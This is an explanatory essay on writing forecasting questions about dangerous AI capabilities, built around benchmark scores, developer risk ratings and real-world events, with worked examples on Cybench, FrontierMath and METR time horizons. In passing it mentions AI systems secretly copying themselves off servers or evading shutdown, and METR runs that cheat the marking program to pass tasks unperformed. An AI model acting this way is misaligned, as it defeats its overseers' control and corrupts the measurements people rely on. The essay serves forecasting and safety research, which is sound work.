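# Wording forecasting questions on dangerous AI capabilities: benchmark scores, developer reports or real-world events

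## What a forecasting question needs, and three ways to settle one

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding its answer. A platform or survey team puts it to many people or to a market. The forecasters reply with probabilities, and the platform scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Metaculus, where thousands of people forecast for points, works this way, as does Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

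Some of these questions concern dangerous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause serious harm. In biology, this means helping someone make or release biological weapons. In cyber, it means breaking into computer systems or disrupting them, and in autonomy, it means acting harmfully with nobody directing the system, for instance by copying itself to other machines or evading a shutdown. Developers track many of the same areas. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists the areas that OpenAI graded from low to critical under its 2023 safety framework: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

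In biology and cyber, the worry is mostly about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Suppose that in a harmless stand-in exercise, 4 of 40 beginners succeed with ordinary internet search, and 10 of 40 succeed with a chatbot as well. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5, and a careful writer states which measure is meant. The users' expertise also matters. *AI and Biological Risk* forecasts that AI will be able to support experts in developing novel biological weapons in late 2026, and novices only in early 2028.

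Nobody can observe an AI system's uplift directly, so the question writer has to choose an observable proxy for it, and most of the difficulty lies in that choice.

### The parts of a question

In *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), for example, Metaculus asked forecasters for the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would have reported a model that rated High or above on CBRN risk before any safeguards were applied.

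The *resolution criteria* are the rules for what counts as Yes, No or a given number, including the deadline and the source used to decide. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and they override the background paragraphs where the two conflict. Metaculus does this for fairness, because if two diligent readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get an undeserved bad score. The crowd's median would also mix answers to two different questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether it came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because it gives no way to tell one sort of AI goal from another.

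The *closing date* is the last moment at which forecasters can change their numbers, and the *resolution date* is when the platform expects to know the answer. For the OpenAI question these were December 31, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Neither date defines the period the question covers, which Metaculus wants stated in the text. This matters for dangerous capabilities because incidents may be disclosed late. If a break-in happens in November and the victim discloses it in February, it falls inside the year by the date of the event but outside it by the date of disclosure.

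The *source* is where the answer comes from. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has the writer decide whether the forecast is about what the source reports or about the truth behind it. Unless the writer specifies otherwise, Metaculus assumes the truth, and if the source disappears its staff try to find an equivalent. The OpenAI question is about the company's report, so a model that OpenAI had graded Medium would have produced a No even if it could help a novice. The checklist also warns against resting a question on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure pick vague ones, but it makes an exception for formal terms. "High" was a formal term while OpenAI kept the scale.

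The *resolver* is the person, panel or platform that applies the criteria. On Metaculus only the staff can do this, and Metaculus rejects questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. Fifteen minutes is enough to read a leaderboard but far too little to work out whether a chatbot made a difference to an attack. For a small number of high-impact questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, one or more named people who decide the outcome.

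*Annulment* closes a question without an answer, and nobody's forecast on it is scored. Since April 2023, Metaculus has labelled a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Both are annulment in the sense used here. For example, the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed, with 421 respondents, included a question on whether OpenAI's persuasion rating would rise from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 40%. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and the question closed without an answer.

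Annulment can also distort forecasts. For example, a question might ask whether any AI system has secretly copied itself off its developer's servers. Evidence could show that one has, but it is hard to imagine what would establish that none has. If the resolver will only declare Yes or annul, a forecaster loses nothing by answering 99%, whatever they believe. For this reason, Metaculus asks that questions have a clear way to resolve No as well as Yes.

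### The Brier score

Platforms use several scoring rules, and the easiest to work with is the Brier score. The modern version, described in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower scores are better. The AI Digest survey also included the OpenAI question on CBRN risk, which had a median forecast of 30% and resolved Yes. A forecast of 30% would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on that question, or 0.09 if the answer had been No. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Metaculus reports an average of 0.108 for its community forecast on questions that resolved in 2021.

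The squaring is there to keep people honest. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for the US Weather Bureau and wanted a check on rain forecasts that would not tempt the forecaster to hedge or play the system. (His own scale ran from 0 to 2, because he added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain.) Suppose you believe the chance is p and you state f. Your expected score is

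p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

You can't control the second term. The first is zero when you state exactly what you believe and positive whenever you overstate or understate your confidence.

The score barely separates good forecasters from complacent ones on questions about rare disasters, which is a serious weakness in this field. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It will happen about once in fifty years, and until it does, people who say 0% will have a better record than people who say 2%. Even after it happens, the difference is tiny. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, the 2% forecaster's scores add up to 0.98 and the 0% forecaster's to 1. A single question is very weak evidence of anyone's skill.

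### One worry, three wordings

One worry is that an AI system could help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone might write the following three short questions about it. The test and the developer in them are invented.

- *Benchmark-anchored* (a score on a named test suite decides): Will any publicly available AI system score above 60% on Test V, a set of written virology problems, by December 31, 2027, according to the leaderboard that the test's makers publish?
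- *Disclosure-anchored* (what a developer states about its own model decides): Will Developer D state in a system card, the document in which it reports a model's test results and risk ratings at release, by December 31, 2027, that one of its models rates High or above on biological risk?
- *Event-anchored* (something that people observe in the world decides): Between January 1 and December 31, 2027, will a person with no training in biology carry out a biological attack in which, by the finding of a court or a national health agency, an AI system gave material help?

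These questions can resolve differently in the same year, and in several ways, though someone skimming a list of forecasts might take them for the same question.

| What happens in 2027 | Test V | Developer D | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model scores 70%; D drops its biology rating; nobody attacks | Yes | Annulled | No |
| Scores stall at 55%; D rates a model High out of caution; nobody attacks | No | Yes | No |
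| Scores stall at 55%; D rates its models Medium; a novice uses an older free model in an attack, and a court establishes it | No | No | Yes |

The first row may look contrived, but it is only what happened to the persuasion question, moved to biology.

The answers diverge because each wording depends on different people doing different things. For the test score, somebody has to run a model on written problems and publish the result. The developer's statement depends on the company's judgment, on where it has set its bar, and on its willingness to publish. For the attack to count, a person must want to do harm, try, get far enough, leave evidence of having used an AI system, and meet investigators who can show that the help mattered. Any of these can fail while the capability is real, which is why a No on the event question is weak reassurance. (Whether a high score goes with real help to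 an attacker is an empirical matter, and there is evidence on it.)

The disclosure wording also relies on a definition it doesn't spell out. As Epoch AI quotes OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model could reach High on CBRN either by letting an expert develop a novel threat or by helping enough that a person with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, could create a threat. Many of the survey's forecasters argued that novel threats would be hard for models, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful uplift, but they were wrong about that, and the question resolved Yes because of it.

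### Rigor against relevance

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. A question is rigorous if a resolver can settle it cleanly against the facts, and relevant if its answer bears on what policy-makers need to know. The most important questions may take decades to settle, by which time it may be too late to act, while those that settle quickly are of debatable importance. They propose using a mix of questions whose weaknesses offset each other, some "rigorously resolvable albeit of shaky relevance" and others the reverse.

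A question's relevance can be measured by how much its answer would change another forecast. In an illustration with made-up probabilities, the chance that annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045 is 45% if AI scores above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, and 10% if it does not. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series is just as easy to settle, but the chance of such growth is 15% either way.

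*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, shows the same tension. It gives one star out of three for importance to the question of when a model will get the maximum score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. It gives three stars to the question of how likely the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet, but marks that question as one that may be impossible to resolve.

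On this scale, benchmark questions sit towards the rigorous end and event questions towards the relevant end. Disclosure questions are harder to place. A system card is public and dated, so the question is usually easy to settle, but its relevance depends on how good the developer's rating is. Event questions have less of an advantage than they seem to, because the likely answer teaches little. A Yes would be momentous, but most people would expect a year with no AI-assisted biological attack whether or not the models can help with one. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* adds that a forecast of high risk may prompt people to reduce the risk, which would make a forecaster who was right look wrong.

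### How wording fails

Bad drafting can make a question lose both rigor and relevance, so the trade-off between them does not excuse it. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasting, lists the common mistakes.

*Ambiguity* is the use of a term that can mean several things. "Will AI be able to help with bioweapons?" has at least two such terms, "able" and "help". On Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, a commenter asked how the author would treat a vague announcement from a laboratory. The author replied that "extensive capacity to aid" would be too vague for a Yes, but that rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would probably be enough. This sensible rule should have been in the criteria from the start.

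*Underspecification* means that the criteria leave out a case that could well arise. For example, a question on OpenAI's persuasion rating is underspecified if it has no rule for what happens if OpenAI stops rating persuasion. Sometimes one sentence is enough to prevent this. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026* has a rule for a changed task set (use the latest official version) and another for a year without published results (resolve as ambiguous).

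A *spurious resolution* fits the question's literal wording but not what the question was meant to find out. For example, "Will criminals use AI in a cyberattack on a hospital?" would resolve Yes if a gang attacked a hospital and used a chatbot only to translate its ransom note.

A *trivial pathway* is an easy, unrelated route to the answer that outweighs the one the question writer had in mind. "Will Developer D rate a model High on cyber?" could resolve Yes because D lowered its bar for that rating, with no change in what its models can do, so forecasters would be predicting D's policy. Epoch AI describes a milder case with Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks. Many respondents considered whether laboratories would want to publish high scores, since these might bring scrutiny. Epoch AI suspects that this is part of why the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%,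 when the best score turned out to be 82%.

The guide also lists badly placed thresholds, such as a pass mark that the best model already beats or that no model will approach before the closing date. Such questions can be resolved without difficulty, but the answers provide no new information.

Precise wording can make a question settle against its intent. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, recalls a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace, with the US Department of Defense as the named source. North Korea launched such a missile, but the Department declined to confirm it, so the market settled as No even though the wording was unambiguous. A question on an AI-assisted attack that requires a government agency to confirm the AI's part could easily go the same way. Forecasters who foresee the problem will adjust their forecasts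 away from what the asker wanted to know, and those who don't will get a bad score. Where the literal wording and the intent seem likely to conflict, Gil suggests leaving some ambiguity in and letting a trusted resolver decide by the intent. Forecasters then have to predict the resolver's decision as well as the event, which will deter some of them.

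## Writing a question on a benchmark score

Benchmark questions are appealing mainly because their answers are numbers, which somebody usually publishes quickly. Forecasters who predict a score of 62% when the result is 82% learn that they were 20 points too low. With a Yes or No question, they would learn only whether the result crossed a threshold.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from past benchmark scores, but nobody has a comparable series of figures for AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of the hacking tasks in Cybench when it had ten attempts at each. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% with the same number of attempts.

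Benchmarks can also supply questions in bulk, which matters more than it might seem. Suppose one forecaster says 70% whenever the chance really is 70%, and a rival says 60%. The rival's expected Brier score is worse by (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 per question. On any single question, though, the better forecaster either gains 0.07 on the rival (if the answer is Yes) or loses 0.13 (if it is No), so luck swamps skill. The standard deviation of that difference is about 0.092, and it takes around (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340 questions before the better forecaster's expected lead is two standard deviations. Nobody will see 340 questions about catastrophes settle, but a platform could plausibly ask about dozens of tests at several dates each. (The calculation assumes independent questions. One strong new model can lift scores on many tests at once, so the real number is higher.)

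### How forecasters did on five benchmarks

The best evidence on how people forecast AI benchmark scores comes from the AI 2025 survey, which also included the questions on OpenAI's risk ratings. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 respondents remained after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Every question was optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each of the five on benchmarks. The survey's aggregate forecast is the median of the respondents' own median forecasts.

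The respondents were not representative of the public, or even of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them through Twitter, its mailing list and its own networks, and some well-known researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines, like human extinction, above 10%. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the group did well on fast-moving benchmarks simply because it expected everything to move fast.

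Epoch AI gives these results for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
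| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 that of an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible.)

This is a good record for forecasts a year ahead. The same respondents forecast a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

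However, the two near-perfect forecasts are less impressive than the table suggests. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%. Epoch AI finds that the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The overall median of 40% was therefore accurate partly because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

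The RE-Bench match has a different problem. The question asked about the original seven tasks, but it was settled by a result from Google's Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five. If m is the average score the model would have got on the other two, the seven-task score is (5 × 1.13 + 2m) / 7. That gives 0.98 if m = 0.6 and 1.24 if m = 1.5. Both values of m are guesses, but they are plausible, since Epoch AI puts the average of the tasks' theoretical maximums at 1.82. Epoch AI also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better than Gemini 3 Pro if tested. The forecast of 1.1 may well have been good, but the published score can't establish that to two decimal places.

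The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that developers would train hard for a test featured so prominently in product announcements, and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, also overestimated the score in its scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted 85% by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%.

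The biggest miss was Cybench. Besides the belief that laboratories would keep high scores quiet, Epoch AI suspects that respondents failed to extend the existing trend. In the few dozen written explanations, respondents pointed instead to how hard the tasks were. The survey materials also contributed. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent therefore forecast a rise of 27 points from too low a baseline. The same rise from the correct baseline would have put the median at 72% and halved the miss. This is only a rough reconstruction, since nobody knows how many respondents reasoned from the baseline, but it suggests that an outdated baseline in a question's background text can do as much damage as a bad rule.

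Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of these ranges contained it on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only 70% did on Cybench. So respondents were somewhat overconfident about Cybench, the benchmark of the five that most directly concerned a dangerous capability.

### What the criteria have to fix

A question about "the best score on Test X by the end of the year" leaves open at least eight choices, each of which can change the answer.

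The writer first has to specify which tasks the question covers. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 tasks from four Capture the Flag competitions, in which teams race to find a secret string hidden in a deliberately flawed computer system. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues meant the collection to grow, so the survey team limited its question to the 40 tasks in the August 2024 version.

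Even with a fixed list, testers often skip some tasks. In October 2025, Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks because the other three were difficult to set up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5%, equivalent to solving about 28.3 tasks. Its score out of 40 would be 70.8% if the skipped tasks counted as failures and 78.3% if they counted as successes. A trader on Manifold argued that the model could be expected to solve at least 30 of the 40, since the three tasks were skipped for technical reasons rather than because they were too hard. That argument is reasonable, but the question's criteria should include a rule for counting skipped tasks.

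A test may also have more than one kind of score. Zhang and colleagues run Cybench either "unguided", where the system has to find the string, or with subtasks, a series of smaller questions that lead to the string. In one guided run, GPT-4o answered four of five subtask questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the string. That run scores 0.8 on the measure that counts correct subtasks and 1 on the measure that counts only the final answer, while a failure on the same task without guidance would score 0. The survey used unguided scores.

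The number of attempts is probably the choice that writers most often leave out. If a system solves task i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, and a task counts as solved when any of k attempts succeeds, the expected score on N tasks is

(1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

The measure usually called pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A task that the system solves one time in five adds 0.2 to the expected number of solved tasks at one attempt and 0.89 at ten. The right k depends on whether the person using the system could tell which attempt had worked. In the survey, Binksmith and colleagues accepted only one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, because a working engineer can't see the hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct. This ruled out the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which was a best-of-five score. For RE-Bench, however, their starting figure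 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best of 128 half-hour attempts. For dangerous capabilities, a question about hacking can fairly allow several attempts, because someone breaking into a computer system knows at once whether an attempt worked. But a novice with ten different answers to a virology problem can't tell which is right, so a question about novices should count only one.

A benchmark score also depends on the tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes or search the web. Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds on their two strongest models. Compared with the standard set-up, a fuller terminal or web search improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance and worsened GPT-4o's. If the criteria allow any scaffold, forecasters have to predict the best pairing of model and software that anyone will build and report. Prescribing one scaffold makes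 results easier to compare over time but will understate what a determined user could do.

People disagree about how much the compute budget matters. In a review of her own survey forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, argues that the exact figure rarely matters, because an AI system usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. Her default is a budget comparable to a human's pay for the same task. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, Anthropic measured 28.9% for Sonnet 4.5 under a limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no such limit, at about $45 per task. Even $45 is probably well below a human's pay for the task, so a cap set at human wages may seldom matter, while a cap of a few dollars can halve the score. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, gives models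 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task in its cyber tests and acknowledges that this understates their abilities.

Refusals can also lower a score, because models often decline harmful requests and a model that declines a hacking task fails it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reported that it monitored for refusals and saw no loss of performance from them. The effect could be much larger for newer systems. Anthropic restricted its stronger Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners, and wrote in that model's card (April 2026) that in general-release models with strong cyber abilities it plans to block prohibited requests and, in many or most cases, high-risk ones such as developing exploits. The same model could then get very different scores depending on who was using it. A question writer worried about what the public can do should ask for the score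 of the public version with safeguards on, while one worried about theft of the model or failing safeguards should ask for the score without them.

Contamination means that the test's problems or answers were in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by using recent competitions. Nearly half of their tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of all but one of the models they tested. That protection is temporary, because any model trained on data from after August 2024 could have seen all 40 tasks, and the benchmark's code and data are public, with a solution script for each task. Keeping a test secret helps only if developers can't see it either, and OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath, has access to its problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back.

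A model's score can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's testing put o3 at about 24% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's best figure was about 18.7%. The survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure as the starting point but used Epoch AI's figures to settle the question, so anyone who extended the trend started about five points too high. Restricting a question to independent testers avoids this problem but leaves out models that only their developers have tested. One compromise is the approach Anthropic took with ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Anthropic ran its own models on the same software and under the same 300-turn limit as the other models, then gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

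Finally, the criteria need a rule for a year in which nobody publishes an eligible score. Annulling the question creates a bias if developers withhold results because they are high, since the question would then be annulled in the years when the answer was most worrying. Using the last eligible score avoids annulment but turns the question into one about published scores, which is acceptable if the wording makes this clear. If there is money for it, the best remedy is for the platform to arrange in advance for a tester to run the leading models shortly before the deadline.

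### The Cybench question, worked through

The survey's question on Cybench was one of the more carefully written, but it still had several of these problems. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* reproduces its rules. The answer was the highest percentage of the original 40 tasks that an AI system had solved by that date, with AI Digest as the source. Developers could use any tools and scaffolding that didn't give the system a systematic unfair advantage over human teams, such as internet access that the humans lacked. The system could make up to ten attempts at each task, because competition teams can generally submit more than one answer. The computing could cost no more than the wages of a human doing the same task to the same standard. A score would be "accordingly adjusted or disqualified" if there was evidence that contamination had substantially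 raised it.

The survey team settled on 82%, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra explains this as 32 correct out of 39, because Anthropic had only reimplemented 39 of the 40 tasks. The missing task makes little difference:

- if it counts as failed, the score is 32/40 = 80%;
- if it counts as solved, the score is 33/40 = 82.5%.

Manifold's traders were betting on ranges, and both figures fall in the one from 75% to 85%.

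The number of attempts is a bigger problem. In the system card, Anthropic gives the 0.82 as an average pass@1, the average success rate with a single attempt at each task. The model would therefore be expected to solve 32 tasks in one pass, but not necessarily the same 32 each time. The rules allowed ten attempts, and a ten-attempt score can't be lower than a one-attempt score from the same tests. How much higher it would be depends on how the failures are spread. Ten attempts would still give 82% if the model always solves the same 32 tasks and never the other seven, but practically 100% if it solves every task 82% of the time. The true ten-attempt score must lie somewhere between. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported 0.6 with one attempt and 76.5% with ten, on slightly different sets of tasks. Opus 4.5 needed three more tasks, or two more if it could also solve the missing one, to reach 35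 of 40 and move into Manifold's next range, 87.5% to 97.5%.

Anthropic later published a different score for Opus 4.5. A chart in the card for Claude Mythos Preview compares four models on 35 of the 40 tasks. *Cybench*, a web page that gives the chart's values in a table, lists Opus 4.5 at 0.89 with one attempt. As a percentage, that falls in the 87.5% to 97.5% range. A score of 0.89 on 35 tasks is about 31.2 tasks, so the score on all 40 would be 78% if the five missing tasks counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes.

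Between the cards, Anthropic left out more tasks and corrected its marking, having found that its graders had marked some successful answers as wrong. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the higher score. Dropping tasks could account for the whole increase. If the model had failed all four of the newly omitted tasks, leaving them out would raise its score from 32 out of 39 (82%) to 32 out of 35 (91%). But the marking errors may also mean that 82% was too low when the survey team used it.

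Opus 4.5 existed before the deadline, but its corrected score came out afterward. Whether the correction should count depends on whether the question is about what the source reports or the truth behind it, a choice that is in Metaculus' checklist but wasn't explicit in the rules. The answer for OSWorld also changed when Epoch AI revised its published score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

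The cost cap was also hard to apply. It depends on the task, since an hour of human work buys far more computing than two minutes does. At an invented wage of $60 an hour, and going by the fastest team's time, the cap for one person's work would be $2 on the easiest task and about $1,490 on the hardest. Ten attempts at the easiest task could then cost at most 20 cents each on average if the cap covers failed attempts, which the wording leaves unclear. The Cybench entry in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card gives no costs, so a resolver could not check the cap from it.

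The contamination rule left the size of any adjustment to the resolver's judgment. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolution and chose the scoring method, committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. The precaution was sensible, but forecasters still had to guess how he would treat a contaminated score.

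Manifold's ranges had gaps because they were designed for scores out of exactly 40, which rise in steps of 2.5 points. No range covered scores between 85% and 87.5%, so a system that solved 34 of 39 tasks, or 87.2%, would have fit none of them. Manifold's matching RE-Bench market, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, avoids this by using ranges that meet and counting a score exactly on a boundary in the higher one.

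The median forecast of 62% was too low on every reading of the model's results. The choice between defensible readings matters much more for forecasts of 80% and 90%, because it decides which of them did better.

### A fuller draft

Here is the virology question from the previous section with the gaps filled. Test V is an invented test with 200 problems.

*What will be the highest score that any publicly available AI system achieves on Test V by December 31, 2027?*

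- *Tasks and scoring.* The score is the percentage of the 200 problems in version 1.0 that the system answers correctly. Problems that the tester did not run count as wrong, and a result covering fewer than 190 problems is not eligible.
- *Attempts.* The system gives one answer to each problem. If the tester repeats the whole test, the average over all repeats counts.
- *Tools and cost.* Any software is allowed except internet search, and no human may help. Computing may cost up to $20 per problem, including discarded work. If the tester does not state the cost, the test's makers estimate it.
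- *Safeguards.* The tester uses the version that ordinary customers can buy or download, with its normal safeguards, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.
- *Who may test.* The test's makers may run it, and so may a developer if the makers have verified its transcripts.
- *Contamination.* A score does not count if the makers have withdrawn it by January 31, 2028. The resolver makes no other adjustment.
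- *Dates and corrections.* The system must be available by December 31, 2027, and the score must be on the makers' leaderboard by January 31, 2028. Later corrections do not change the answer.
- *No new score.* If no eligible score appears during 2027, the best earlier one stands. If there has never been one, the question is annulled.

Some of these choices are debatable. Counting unrun problems as wrong will understate a system's ability when the tester skips a few, but the resolver doesn't have to guess, and forecasters can allow for the effect. The $20 limit is arbitrary, and a writer concerned about well-funded attackers would raise it. A writer interested in what a model could do if its safeguards failed would rewrite the fourth rule and drop "publicly available" from the question.

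## When the benchmark changes before the question closes

The draft question about Test V assumes that the test will still exist at the end of 2027, with the same problems and enough difficulty left to tell models apart. Many AI tests don't last that long. Four different things can happen to a test while a question about it is open:

- *Saturation*: scores come so near the maximum that the test no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones.
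- *Correction*: the makers fix faulty problems or faulty marking, and the scores move.
- *Withdrawal*: the makers, or a developer whose scores matter, stop using the test.
- *Change of method*: the tasks or the statistics behind the score change, but the name stays the same.

### Saturation, correction and withdrawal

Anthropic's system cards show Cybench saturating in 2026. In April's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, then about five months old, scored 0.89. A newer model can improve on that by at most 11 percentage points, or about four of the 35 tasks, however much better it is at hacking. A question like "Will any model exceed 60% on Cybench?" still works and resolves Yes. But questions about the size of a gain are no longer useful, and thresholds near the top become fragile because one broken task or marking error can decide the answer.

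On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a model had solved 30 of the 50, or 60%, and the only change was the removal of seven problems. If the model had solved all seven, its score would fall to 23 out of 43, or 53%. If it had solved none of them, its score would rise to 30 out of 43, or 70%. The answer to a question with a 65% threshold could therefore change even though the model and its work stayed the same.

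SWE-bench Verified, the test built from real problems in Python software, is an example of a withdrawn benchmark. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of it and said that the test had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions.

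Those figures may help explain why scores stopped near 81% in 2025, which had puzzled Epoch AI. If 138 problems are 27.6% of the set, the set has 500, and the 59.4% of those 138 that are flawed come to 82. A model that solved all the others would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. This ceiling is rough because a flawed test case may still accept some correct solutions, and a model that remembers the published fix can pass anyway. The median forecaster, who said 88%, may have judged the models' ability correctly but missed the flaws in the test.

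Anyone can still run SWE-bench Verified despite OpenAI's decision. But a question about "the best score by the end of the year" covers only those who still report scores, and the question's writer can't know in advance who will stop.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Changes of method are easiest to see in the time horizon, probably the most widely quoted measure of what AI systems can do on their own. The research organization METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

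METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark.
2. It pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of two hours and eight hours average to four. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
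3. It runs each AI system six times on every task. Reviewers check runs that may have cheated, by getting the marking program to award a pass without doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

The curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. This means that the odds of success on a task of length t are

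odds = (h / t)ᵏ,

where h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With k = 1, doubling the length halves the odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon would then be a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is about what METR found for Mythos Preview, with "at least 16 hours" at 50% and, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 4 hours at 80%.

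METR stresses that a 24-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 24 hours is the time the task would take a person with little prior context, like a new hire, and equals three eight-hour working days. A question's background text should explain this, because some forecasters will otherwise mistakenly take the figure to mean that the system can run unattended for a day.

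METR's horizon measure works as long as the suite has tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs easy tasks that a model can do and hard ones that it can't, to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

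The formula shows why estimates at the top end are so imprecise. Suppose a model succeeds on half of the 16-hour tasks, so its horizon h is 16 hours. If it succeeded on 80% of them, the odds would be 4 to 1, and with k = 1 the horizon would be 64 hours. In a suite with 31 long tasks, about nine more successes would produce that fourfold jump. METR added Mythos Preview to its page on May 8, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

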